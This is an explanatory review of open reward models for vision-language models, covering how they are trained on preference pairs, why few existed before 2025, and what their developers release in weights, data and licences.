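# Open reward models for vision-language models: why they were scarce and how their preference data is built

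## What a multimodal reward model is and how it learns from preference pairs

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, or picks the better of two responses, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use reward models to filter out worse answers and to train AI systems to give better ones. A multimodal reward model does this for prompts that may contain images or video as well as text. The answers it scores usually come from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. A few multimodal reward models also attempt the related task of judging AI-generated images.

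The approach suits cases where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to problems that are hard to specify because people cannot fully express their preferences. People can still say which of two answers is better, and reward models learn from these comparisons.

*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image paired with the question "What is the attire of the kayaker?", which a VLM answers with "Yellow". Suppose this answer is correct and a second answer is "Red". The second answer is a hallucination, a statement in a response that the image or video does not support. A human annotator or an AI judge may mark the first answer as better. An AI judge is a general-purpose model, often a closed one, that a developer prompts to score or rank responses. If the question has a known answer,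 a verifier can compare the responses instead. A verifier is a program that checks a response against the known answer or a stated constraint.

The result is a preference pair: one prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A preference corpus is a collection of such pairs, used to train a reward model or to tune a VLM directly. The label records only that "Yellow" beats "Red", not that the colour was the reason, so a model can learn some other pattern in the corpus. If chosen answers tend to share a certain wording, the model may learn to favour that wording instead of the quality of the answer. Researchers call this link between wording and label "style bias".

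### From a VLM to a scorer

Developers usually make a multimodal reward model by changing the last layer of a finished VLM, which already relates images to words. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this conversion for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter VLM from Alibaba Cloud. Its vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of features, one for each small patch. A projector converts these features into a compact set of visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the question's tokens (words or fragments of words). The language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. In the original VLM, a final layer uses the latest token's hidden state to predict the next token.

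The reward model keeps the encoder, the projector and the language model. Only the word-predicting layer goes, and a scoring layer takes its place, which maps a hidden state to a single number. In the simplest form the score is

`r = w · h + b`

where `h` is the hidden state and training sets the weights `w` and the offset `b`. The image, the question and the complete answer all go in together, and the model writes nothing. Wang and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of the answer, by which point the language model has processed everything before it. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, average the hidden states of all tokens instead.

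Both teams freeze the vision encoder, so training on preference pairs does not change its weights. This preserves what the encoder learned from far more images than any preference corpus contains. But if the encoder's features do not separate yellow from red, no amount of preference data will teach the scoring layer to tell the two kayakers apart.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

In the kayaker example, the model runs once with "Yellow" as the answer and once with "Red". Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. Training requires a measure of how well these scores agree with the label. For nearly all discriminative reward models, that measure comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons.

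Bradley and Terry's model assigns each item a hidden strength `p`, and the probability that item *i* beats item *j* is `p_i / (p_i + p_j)`. Strengths must be positive, whereas a scoring layer can output any number, so the strength of an answer is set at `e` to the power of its score. "Yellow" then has a strength of 3.32 and "Red" one of 1.49, and the probability that "Yellow" wins is 3.32 / 4.81, or 0.69. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of the chosen answer gives the more usual form:

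`P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)`

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability:

`loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)`

At a probability of 0.69 the loss is 0.37. If the model had scored "Red" at 1.2 and "Yellow" at 0.4, the probability of the correct order would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability, so it is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore affect training most, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect. For the same reason, a mislabelled pair has an outsized effect, which grows as the model improves.

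The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.4, and adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt does not affect training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, even with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

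A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, since both answers in a pair may be poor. Comparing scores across prompts is also risky. Zang and colleagues found that their model's average score differed among general questions, text-rich images such as documents, and reasoning problems.

One can check whether the model puts the two responses in each unseen pair in the right order. Overall accuracy is the share of all test pairs that it judges correctly, and macro accuracy is the unweighted average of its accuracies on the benchmark's categories. For example, a model that is right on 90% of 900 hallucination pairs and 50% of 100 reasoning pairs has an overall accuracy of 86% but a macro accuracy of 70%.

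The loss also doesn't account for how much better the chosen answer was. Annotators often grade answers on a scale, such as 1 to 5, but Lambert notes that the most common practice is to reduce the grades to chosen and rejected. For Llama 2, Meta kept the extra information by subtracting a margin inside the sigmoid, so the required gap in scores was larger between answers graded 5 and 2 than between answers graded 5 and 4. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

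Developers must still decide how close in quality the two answers in a pair should be. For Skywork-VL Reward, Wang and colleagues left out pairs of equal or nearly equal quality as ambiguous. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* favours pairs that are relatively close in reward, because the mathematics becomes unstable when one answer is almost certain to win. These positions are compatible because a close pair is more informative than a lopsided one when labelled correctly, but is also more likely to be mislabelled.

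The Bradley-Terry model simplifies preferences by giving each answer one score and treating disagreement between annotators as noise. It therefore cannot represent a consistent split between annotators who want detail and those who want brevity. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well in practice.

### Kinds of reward model

A discriminative reward model has a scoring layer that outputs a single number for a response. Such a model is simple and needs little compute to run, but it doesn't explain its scores. These models conventionally process each response in a separate pass through the network, so the order of the responses cannot affect the scores. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a variant that scores all the candidate responses in a single pass.

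A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and writes its verdict as text, often with reasons. Its input contains the image, the question, both answers and an instruction to compare them. In the basic version described by Wang, Huo and colleagues, training raises the probability of the token "A" or "B" that matches the human label. Newer versions write a chain of reasoning before the verdict. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, with one point for output in the required format and one for a verdict that agrees with the label. An AI judge works in the same way but without this training.

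Generative models can use the reasoning ability of the underlying VLM, and a person can read why an answer lost. But they also depend heavily on that ability, and because they are given several answers at once, they are prone to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the list.

In the third design, the model critiques an answer before scoring it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *MM-RLHF* because a score alone is opaque and discards the explanations their annotators had written. One output layer generates the critique, and a second assigns a score based on the image, the question, the answer and the critique. During training, the scoring layer receives critiques based on the annotators' reasons instead of the model's own critiques, which are unreliable early on.

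The team tested the idea on 170 pairs from its own dataset, counting how often a model ranked every pair for a prompt correctly. A plain scoring layer did so for about 50% of prompts. Training on the annotators' short reasons improved the figure by 5%, and training on versions expanded by GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, improved it by 17%. When the researchers supplied human critiques at test time, the figure reached roughly 90%. The test is small, but the last result suggests that the weak point is critique quality, not the step from critique to score. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this design semi-scalar and likewise describes it as heavily dependent on critique quality, with unsatisfactory results so far.

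Researchers disagree on whether discriminative or generative reward models are winning. In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues report that the field has shifted from discriminative to generative models. *DT2IT-MRM*, published a month later, describes a discriminative model and claims the best overall result to that date on three multimodal benchmarks. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, generative models still tend to trail on tests of reward models.

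Reward models also differ in how much of an answer each score covers. An outcome reward model, as most multimodal papers use the term, assigns one score to the whole response, while a process reward model scores each reasoning step. The answer "Yellow" has no steps to score, but a question about a bar chart may require a VLM to read two bars, subtract one value from the other and convert the result to a percentage. Two errors can cancel out and leave a correct final answer. *VRPRM* (2025) argues for scoring steps because an outcome reward provides one bit of information and can reward a lucky guess, while step labels show where the first error occurred.

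Step labels are harder to collect because each answer needs many of them. *VisualPRM* (2025) collected about 400,000 items of multimodal process data and reported that a model trained on them selected better answers than outcome reward models did.

### Three uses

The first use of a reward model is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The VLM normally goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beforehand, which trains it to imitate example answers but gives it no examples of what to avoid. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, needs a reward for each new response, and a reward model can supply one however many responses the training produces. The VLM generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. PPO makes answers that beat the estimate more probable and answers that fall short less probable.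 It limits the size of each update, and developers also keep the VLM close to its starting point, because the reward is only a proxy for what people want and optimising for it too far makes the VLM worse. A developer may not need a reward model where a verifier can check the answer, but open-ended description and conversation have no reference for a verifier to check against.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a VLM on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces an answer's score with a measure of how much more probable the answer has become under the VLM since training began. Some researchers therefore call a model tuned with DPO an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model is still useful alongside DPO because it can label new pairs far more cheaply than human annotators can.

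Best-of-N selection leaves the VLM unchanged. The VLM generates N answers to the same prompt, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires N times as much generation, plus the scoring. Zang and colleagues tried it with four answers per prompt, and scores rose on all four of the chat and instruction-following benchmarks they used. The average answer grew only from 274 to 283 tokens, so longer answers do not explain much of the gain. However, an AI judge graded the answers, and its preferences may overlap with those of the reward model, whose training labels came partly from GPT-4o.

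The third use is cleaning training data. A developer scores the question-and-answer examples in an existing dataset and inspects or removes the lowest-scoring ones. In two public training datasets, one of images and one of video, Zang and colleagues found that low scores were associated with hallucinations, empty answers and text that did not match its image or video. They illustrate this with examples but do not report how many good question-and-answer pairs a cut-off would discard. Unlike the other uses, cleaning with a single cut-off requires scores to be comparable across prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to compare answers to the same prompt, as best-of-N does, so the scale can shift from one prompt to another.

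## Why open multimodal reward models were scarce

In January 2025, there were dozens of public reward models for text, but very few public models could score answers about images, and even fewer could score answers about video. Zang and colleagues, who published IXC-2.5-Reward that month, said they built it because of this shortage. They attributed the shortage to a lack of visual preference data, a narrow focus on hallucination and weak base models.

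### The field in January 2025

The best count of text-only reward models comes from *RewardBench*, a benchmark and public leaderboard that the Allen Institute for AI launched in March 2024. The Interconnects newsletter post announcing the launch, *Evaluations*, reported more than 30 models tested, and the accompanying paper, *RewardBench* (2024), reported over 80. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 150 entries. Its snapshot of the top 30 dates from December 2024, so the total in January 2025 was probably not far below that count.

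Not every entry on the leaderboard is an open reward model. Hugging Face, which hosts it, includes among the entry types models tuned with DPO, models prompted to choose between two answers, and a random baseline. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that only three of the ten best generative entries were publicly accessible on 2 December 2024. Discriminative models were easier to obtain. The paper considered the ten best for its tests and dropped three, each because a newer version existed.

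Researchers had published only a handful of reward models for text answers to visual questions. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) presented an early one along with LLaVA-RLHF, a VLM trained with 10,000 human comparisons of answers about images. LLaVA-Critic (2024) is an open VLM trained to score and rank answers about images. *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) described a reward model that learned from both text and image preferences. IXC-2.5-Reward also covered video.

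Visual reward models were not especially rare, but most of them judged generated images or videos rather than text answers. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) compares eight earlier visual reward models, seven of which judged generated images or videos. Only LLaVA-Critic judged answers about images, and none judged answers about video. Adding LLaVA-RLHF, RoVRM and IXC-2.5-Reward, which the comparison omits, brings the number of models that judged text answers to only four.

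### Few visual preferences, mostly about hallucination

A reward model can learn only the distinctions that its preference pairs contain, and most public pairs contained no image. For RoVRM, Wang and colleagues used about 83,000 image pairs from RLAIF-V, which they believed to be the largest open visual preference dataset. The text dataset they used, UltraFeedback, supplied more than 340,000 pairs. Video pairs were even scarcer, and the video preference dataset that Wang, Zang and colleagues later used had 17,000.

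The RoVRM experiments also give some idea of how much the shortage mattered. The researchers trained the reward model first on text preferences, then on the visual pairs with captions in place of the images, and finally on the images themselves. They then used it to pick the best of eight responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM. The selected responses scored 8.4 points higher on LLaVA-Bench, a test of visual conversation, than those picked by a conventional visual reward model. Text preferences therefore made up for some of the missing visual ones. Of all the proposed causes, the lack of data has the most direct evidence.

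But the shortage of preference pairs affected DPO too. When Wang and colleagues applied the same recipe to DPO on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the model scored 17.82 points higher on another benchmark than with standard DPO. Both methods need preference pairs, so the shortage cannot by itself explain why researchers tuned VLMs with DPO instead of building reward models.

The visual preference pairs that did exist focused heavily on hallucination. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, November 2024) drew on five existing preference datasets to build a benchmark of 1,250 pairs. Three of these datasets, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, concern hallucination, while VLFeedback and WildVision cover general questions. The LLaVA-RLHF team had also instructed crowdworkers to look for hallucinations when comparing answers. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that VLM alignment research had still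 made progress mainly in specific areas such as hallucination.

Hallucination pairs teach a reward model to penalise invented objects, but they contain much less information about which of two faithful answers better explains a chart, follows the user's instructions or solves a geometry problem. Zang and colleagues blame this narrow data for the narrow scope of earlier reward models. That is a plausible inference, but they don't compare a VLM trained on hallucination pairs with the same VLM trained on a broader mix.

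### Weak base models

A multimodal reward model depends on its base VLM to process images. Zang and colleagues say that earlier multimodal reward models were much worse than text-only ones because they were built on relatively weak VLMs.

Li and colleagues prompted 16 VLMs to act as judges on VL-RewardBench, and many open ones did worse than random guessing. Qwen2-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, judged 28.3% of pairs correctly. The judges' error rates exceeded 67% on pairs that depended on whether an object was present or what it was, compared with 41.8% on reasoning pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that the judges' main weakness is perception.

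The way the team selected its pairs complicates this reading. For the general and hallucination categories, it kept only pairs that four small VLMs, including Qwen2-VL-7B, had all misjudged, so that model was almost certain to score very low. The team did not filter the reasoning pairs this way, which partly explains the contrast between perception and reasoning. On the reasoning pairs, the open VLMs did poorly but no worse than chance, scoring between 51.1% and 62.0%, while GPT-4o scored 70.5%.

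Li and colleagues also report that training LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another open VLM, as a judge raised its accuracy by 14.7%. IXC-2.5-Reward, which has 7 billion parameters and was built on a VLM its developers had finished in 2024, scored 65.8% on VL-RewardBench, the same as GPT-4o. That score may overstate its ability, because its training data and the benchmark share some source datasets. Base models good enough for a useful reward model therefore seem to have existed before anyone published a reward model this broad.

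The choice of base model can affect how well a text-only reward model performs. Ahrabian and colleagues turned 40 chat models into reward models and found that the best base in each size group beat the usual choice, Meta's Llama 3, by 3% to 14%. Llama 3 was still a strong default for developers of text-only reward models, and more than half of the top 30 RewardBench entries started from it.

### Labels that require a close look at the image

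An annotator comparing two answers about an image has to check their claims against the image. This took about 65 seconds per pair for VL-RewardBench and more than eight minutes per long question for MM-RLHF, whose annotators also scored the answers and gave reasons. The work is slow, but neither team reports times for comparable text-only pairs, so these figures don't show whether the image is the cause.

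People can judge some images quickly. One dataset that Wang, Zang and colleagues used contains 700,000 human votes on generated images, and each voter chose between two pictures, often at a glance. Comparing text answers can take more careful reading, because a single wrong detail in a long paragraph can decide which answer is better. This difference may help explain why reward models for generated images appeared sooner and in greater numbers.

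Developers could use an AI judge to compare responses, but the judge also needs good visual perception. Zhang and colleagues paid for human annotation because they found that GPT-4o performed significantly worse than human experts at this task.

### No common test before November 2024

Without a benchmark, a developer can find out whether a reward model works only by using it to train another model and testing the result. Ahrabian and colleagues describe this as one of the biggest difficulties for text-only reward models before standard benchmarks appeared, because the training is expensive. RewardBench removed the difficulty for text in March 2024, and VL-RewardBench did the same for images eight months later.

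A few tests already existed, but according to *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), they covered only general visual question answering, and their labels did not come from human experts. Li and colleagues add that an AI judge's labels can carry its biases, such as a preference for a particular style.

It is less clear that the missing benchmark caused the shortage. Zang and colleagues argue instead that the scarcity of multimodal reward models held back benchmark development, though both could be true. The number of entries on RewardBench grew quickly after its launch, but text-only reward models also had more data and a larger community. IXC-2.5-Reward appeared only two months after VL-RewardBench, which is probably too soon for the benchmark to have prompted it.

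### Substitutes for a learned reward model

DPO was the most important substitute for a reward model, since it trains directly on preference pairs. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) describes a typical procedure. A VLM describes an image in detail, and GPT-4 uses existing annotations of the image to find and correct hallucinations. GPT-4 then rewrites the examples in a consistent style, and DPO trains the VLM on the resulting pairs.

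The paper favours DPO because it is much simpler than PPO and, according to the original work on DPO, performs better. Zang and colleagues instead write that the lack of reward models forced researchers to use DPO. Text-only research also suggests that some researchers chose it freely. Text-only reward models were plentiful by 2025, yet *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes reports that simpler methods of this type work better in many cases.

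The second substitute was a closed model used as a judge. Yasunaga and colleagues point out that anyone can turn a VLM into a judge by prompting it, so such judges are far more available than trained reward models. To build VLFeedback, according to *Anyprefer* (2025), researchers collected answers from 12 VLMs and had OpenAI's GPT-4V rate them for helpfulness, visual accuracy and ethical considerations.

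Using a closed judge to label a dataset once is affordable, but the cost adds up in reinforcement learning. RoVRM's reinforcement-learning stage used 50,000 prompts, so scoring one answer per prompt with a closed judge would take 50,000 calls per pass. Zang and colleagues call reliance on closed judges expensive and unsustainable at scale.

Verifiers were the third substitute, used for tasks such as mathematics. They were already in use for text by 2024, when the open language model Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with rewards from verifiers.

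### How the shortage sustained itself

PPO is on-policy, so the VLM learns from answers it has just generated. A fixed preference dataset has no labels for them because annotators compiled it before the answers existed. For open-ended visual chat, where no verifier can score the answers, a team that wanted to use PPO therefore needed a reward model first. DPO in its usual form is off-policy and learns from answers collected beforehand, often from other models.

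Zang and colleagues describe this scarcity as a bottleneck. That is slightly too strong, since the LLaVA-RLHF and RoVRM teams both ran reinforcement learning on VLMs, but each had to train its own reward model to do so. Teams without the data or budget for that had good reason to choose DPO, which produces no separate reward model for other teams to use.

The shortage of open reward models also kept preference data scarce. Wang, Zang and colleagues note that labelling new pairs with a reward model was already popular. Without an open one, developers needed a person or a closed judge model to label each new pair, or a question with a known answer.

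Results on text models suggest that one or two public reward models would not have met every developer's needs. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can work significantly worse when the reward model and the model being trained come from different families. If this holds for VLMs, a developer training a Qwen model would gain less from IXC-2.5-Reward, which is built on InternLM, than from a similar reward model built on Qwen.

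Zang and colleagues built IXC-2.5-Reward from the VLM IXC-2.5, then used the reward model to train IXC-2.5 with PPO. The trained model's score on WildVision, a benchmark of questions from real users, rose from 37.5 to 74.6. On MM-Vet v2, which tests a broader set of skills, it rose from 45.8 to 54.8. Scores for general knowledge and mathematical reasoning changed little, as the team intended when it chose prompts mainly to improve conversation and instruction following.

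An AI judge graded the chat benchmarks, and the researchers found that such judges can inflate the scores of long answers. The baseline was also the VLM before reinforcement learning, not the same VLM after DPO on the same pairs. The results show that an open reward model made PPO practical for visual chat, but not how much the field had lost by relying on DPO.

### What had changed by 2026

The data shortage eased first, with two collections that extend well beyond hallucination. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues released MM-RLHF, which has more than 120,000 human-labelled comparisons, some of them on video. Wang, Zang and colleagues assembled about 236,000 examples from existing datasets. Roughly 101,000 of these concern answers about images or video, and the rest concern generated images or video.

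Benchmarks also became easier to find. Multimodal RewardBench added 5,211 labelled pairs in areas such as safety, coding and expert knowledge. By mid-2025, Malik and colleagues cited several tests for multimodal reward models and for models that score visual reasoning step by step. New reward models kept appearing, including *BaseReward* (2025), which its developers present as a strong baseline for others to build on.

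Base models improved unevenly as judges. *Learning What Matters* (2026) compares several reward models on VL-RewardBench, including three open ones with 7 billion parameters. Skywork-VL Reward, which is built on the newer Qwen2.5-VL, has an overall accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 66.2% for IXC-2.5-Reward and 50.2% for the MM-RLHF reward model. Skywork-VL Reward reaches 79.8% on hallucination pairs. On reasoning pairs, the three models score between 57.6% and 60.9%, no better than the best open VLMs that Li and colleagues had prompted in 2024. By this measure, the open reward models of 2025 had improved far more at detecting hallucinations than at judging reasoning.

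Human labelling takes as much work as it did before, because an annotator still has to inspect the image. Better AI judges may have reduced the need for human labels, but the judges' mistakes may carry over to the reward models they help train.

### Whether verifiers make reward models unnecessary

The success of verifiers suggests that the shortage may have mattered less than Zang and colleagues thought. If a question has a known answer, a verifier can check a response against it with very little computation and no preference data, and flattery or confident wording doesn't affect the result. A learned reward model only approximates this check. For example, one group of text prompts in RewardBench 2 sets a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter "u". A short program can check each response exactly, but the benchmark's leading reward model picked the compliant response for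 only 66.3% of these prompts.

Learned reward models are useful mainly for judging responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a fairy tale based on a painting or describing a street scene in detail. Yasunaga and colleagues included such prompts in their benchmark and needed human annotators to compare the answers. Even when a prompt sets a checkable constraint, meeting it is only part of what makes an answer good. For the constrained prompts in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues also had to confirm by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the response worse in other ways.

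Even when a question has a known answer, matching it does not show that a response's reasoning is sound. For college-level and mathematical questions, Yasunaga and colleagues first used the known answers to sort responses into correct and incorrect. Experts then read the reasoning in the correct responses, and the team discarded 40% of the samples because that reasoning was flawed. A verifier that checks only the final answer would have accepted those responses. The figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary questions, because the team had already removed questions that the VLM always answered correctly. Flawed reasoning also matters less to a developer who wants only correct final answers than to one whose users will read the explanation.

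Zang and colleagues combined the two methods to label the new training pairs for IXC-2.5-Reward, using verifiers for mathematics and instruction following, and GPT-4o for general questions and text-rich images.

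## What developers release and what they keep private

Reward models described as "open" differ in what their developers release. Skywork AI lets people download Skywork-VL Reward but trained it partly on comparisons it collected in-house. The BaseReward team published most of its training recipe in September 2025, but a rival team reported in April 2026 that the model itself was still unavailable.

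### The parts of a release

The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can score answers, run the reward model on a new benchmark or train it further. But the weights reveal little about the training data. To study that data, an outsider needs both the preference pairs and the images, which may come from elsewhere and carry different terms. For example, a label preferring "Yellow" to "Red" as an answer about a photograph of a kayaker is useless without the photograph.

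When an AI judge labels the data, its prompt determines what counts as a better answer. Zhang and colleagues print their full labelling prompt in *DT2IT-MRM*. They ask GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, to score each answer from 0 to 10 on accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics, and to decide how much each criterion counts. If a question needs no creativity, every answer gets 10 for creativity. They include the dataset's reference answer in the prompt, with a warning that it may contain errors, and tell the judge that a longer answer is not necessarily better. The finished pairs do not show the criteria, weights, scores or instructions.

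Training code and settings let other developers repeat the training run. A developer can release any of these parts without the others and license each one differently.

Other teams soon reuse the pairs that developers release. Zhang and colleagues started with 470,000 newly built pairs and expanded the set to 929,000, mostly by adding cleaned pairs from five open datasets, including MM-RLHF. *BaseReward* used about 200,000 pairs compiled for R1-Reward, a generative reward model from 2025, and some of those pairs also came from MM-RLHF.

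Open weights let rivals check a developer's claims. R1-Reward's published overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 71.9%, but the released model scored 50.8% when Zhang and colleagues ran it. They report that the original test always placed the chosen answer first and that its code for reading the verdicts was unreliable. The model also fell into repetitive loops that left many responses without a readable verdict, so part of the gap may depend on how each test counts those failures.

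### What can be downloaded

Most of the main multimodal reward models have public weights. The table shows what their developers had released, based mostly on project pages from April to August 2026.

| Reward model | Weights | Preference pairs | Code and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Public | A portion | Training code public; Apache-2.0 for code, separate terms for weights |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | Public | Public | Training code public; MIT licence on the model |
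| Skywork-VL Reward | Public, after sharing contact details | Partly in-house (about 50,000 pairs) | MIT licence on the model |
| UnifiedReward | Public | Public | Public repository |
| Omni-Reward | Public | Public | Code public |
| BaseReward | Unreleased, according to a rival team in April 2026 | Mostly existing public datasets | Recipe in the paper |
| DT2IT-MRM | No link in the paper | No link in the paper | Labelling prompt in the paper |

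MM-RLHF and Omni-Reward are among the most complete releases. Zhang and colleagues host MM-RLHF's reward model, preference dataset and benchmark on Hugging Face. The model card, *The Next Step Forward in Multimodal LLM Alignment* (2025), lists an MIT licence and links to the training code and an evaluation suite.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents reward models that cover audio and 3D objects as well as text, images and video. The paper links to the models, data, code and benchmark, and lists the size of each of the corpus's 13 subsets. About 248,000 of the corpus's 317,000 pairs come from existing datasets. For the rest, GPT-4o took an existing pair and wrote a user preference that favoured one of the two answers. Three other models then checked the label. Outsiders can therefore trace most of the corpus to its source, although GPT-4o itself is a closed model.

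UnifiedReward also has public data. *Unified-Reward-7B*, published by the project's Hugging Face account, CodeGoat24, links to collections of both the models and the datasets.

The terms for IXC-2.5-Reward are harder to interpret. InternLM, the project that published the model, announced in May 2025 that it had released the training code and "a portion of our training data". On the model card, InternLM puts the code under Apache-2.0, a permissive licence, and describes the weights as open for academic research and free for commercial use, but then directs anyone who wants a commercial licence to an application form. The licence file in InternLM's repository might have clarified whether a company must apply, but it was empty in April 2026.

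Skywork (2025) released Skywork-VL Reward in April 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets recipients use, change, sell and pass on copies. A year later, Skywork required users to log in, accept conditions and share their contact information before downloading the files. Because anyone who already has the model may redistribute it, the requirement probably does more to record who downloads it than to restrict its use.

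*DT2IT-MRM* contains no download links. An online index lists a GitHub repository for Zhang and colleagues' project, but the listing does not show whether the repository contains model weights or preference pairs.

### Open weights with private data, and the reverse

Wang and colleagues say they released Skywork-VL Reward to promote transparency and reproducibility, but about 50,000 of its roughly 190,000 training pairs are in-house human comparisons. Outsiders can test the model, as Zhang and colleagues did on two benchmarks, but they can't retrain it on the same data or check the in-house pairs for style bias or overlap with benchmarks. GPT-4o, a closed model, also helped curate the data.

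Most of BaseReward's training recipe is public. The model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a two-layer scoring head, trained on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The paper specifies the loss, learning rate and batch size. It also lists seven training datasets, with about 2.8 million pairs in all, and links to six of them. The seventh, labelled "Others", has 63,000 text-only pairs, about 2% of the total, and the paper describes its source only as "WildChat, swe-arena, etc."

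In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues write that BaseReward's results cannot be reproduced because the model is not open and some of its training data is unavailable. Outsiders indeed cannot rerun the model behind the published scores, but a well-funded team could train a close copy because little of the data is unaccounted for. A third-party summary of *BaseReward* still listed its code as "to be confirmed" in June 2026, which is weak evidence that nothing had been released by then.

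Zhang and colleagues also found that BaseReward's category scores on VL-RewardBench do not match its overall accuracy. A weighted average of the scores supports this finding. About 60% of the benchmark's pairs test hallucination. BaseReward's reported scores of 68.6% on general questions, 92.2% on hallucination and 81.8% on reasoning should therefore combine to about 86%, but its reported overall accuracy is 82.2%. The same calculation gives the correct totals for Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward. The error does not obviously favor BaseReward, since the overall figure is lower than the category scores imply, but an outsider would need the model's weights to find out which number is wrong.

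Skywork-VL Reward is the better choice for a developer who needs a working scorer, even though it uses private data. A team building its own reward model will find BaseReward more useful, since it compares designs and datasets one at a time.

Another team may be unable to repeat the labelling even with every pair and prompt. For *DT2IT-MRM*, GPT-5.2 scored the candidate answers alongside one another and then scored each answer alone. To check those labels from scratch, a team would need the same version of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI controls how long that version stays available. Cost could also be a barrier, as Zhang and colleagues call relabelling large open datasets with a closed model "prohibitively costly".

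### Arena's reward models

Arena runs leaderboards that rank AI models by the votes of people who compare two responses to the same prompt. A newly launched model has few votes, so Arena trained reward models to generate votes in place of people's. Its system, AutoEval, produces a ranking in under an hour, and Arena updates the scores once enough human votes arrive. AutoEval covers text, vision, image generation and coding.

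Arena trained its discriminative reward model on millions of comparisons from live votes. To rank a new model, Arena samples real prompts and pairs of existing responses. The new model answers each prompt, its response replaces one of the pair, and the reward model scores the new pair. A formula equivalent to the Bradley-Terry probability turns the two scores into a fractional vote. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4, for example, would count as about 0.69 of a vote for the first response. Arena then combines these votes with the human votes for other models.

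To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting rankings correlated above 0.98 with those from live votes. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when their live scores differed by more than 10 points. Arena also reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading AI judges, including GPT-5.

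These are Arena's own results, and they measure agreement with Arena's voters. That is the right test for forecasting a leaderboard, but a weaker test of whether a response describes an image accurately, because voters can overlook a wrong detail. The high correlation is also easier to achieve across a wide range of models than among close competitors. Arena notes that even live votes cannot separate models within 5 points of each other. Arena gives no separate accuracy figure for responses about images.

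Arena trained another reward model, which judges generated images, on over 3 million preference pairs. The model scored more than 9 points higher than the next best model of the same type on MMRB2, a 2026 benchmark from Meta. BaseReward is the only project in the table with a training set of similar size, about 2.8 million pairs. *DT2IT-MRM* uses 929,000 pairs, some from people's judgements of generated images.

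Arena describes its leaderboards as a public good, but its announcement includes no download links for the reward models or the votes used to train them. It also omits the base model's name and size. Outsiders can check the leaderboard by comparing AutoEval's provisional scores with the later human ones, but they cannot use the reward model to train a VLM or find out which kinds of answer it favours. Smaller collections of votes are public, including WildVision-Battle, which Zhang and colleagues used.

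### What the developers of large VLMs disclose

Companies that train large VLMs often describe their reward models in technical reports. In January 2025, Zang and colleagues complained that the implementation details of proprietary reward models were often unclear. Later reports reveal more, and *BaseReward* summarises the reward model designs for four VLMs.

ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL and Kuaishou's Keye-VL both use generative reward models. Seed1.5-VL's reward model compares new answers with a reference answer and outputs only "1" or "2" to indicate the better one. Xiaomi used two reward models for MiMo-VL, one for text-only questions and one for multimodal tasks. Zhipu AI used different reward methods for different kinds of data in GLM-4.1V-Thinking, so there is no single reward model to release.

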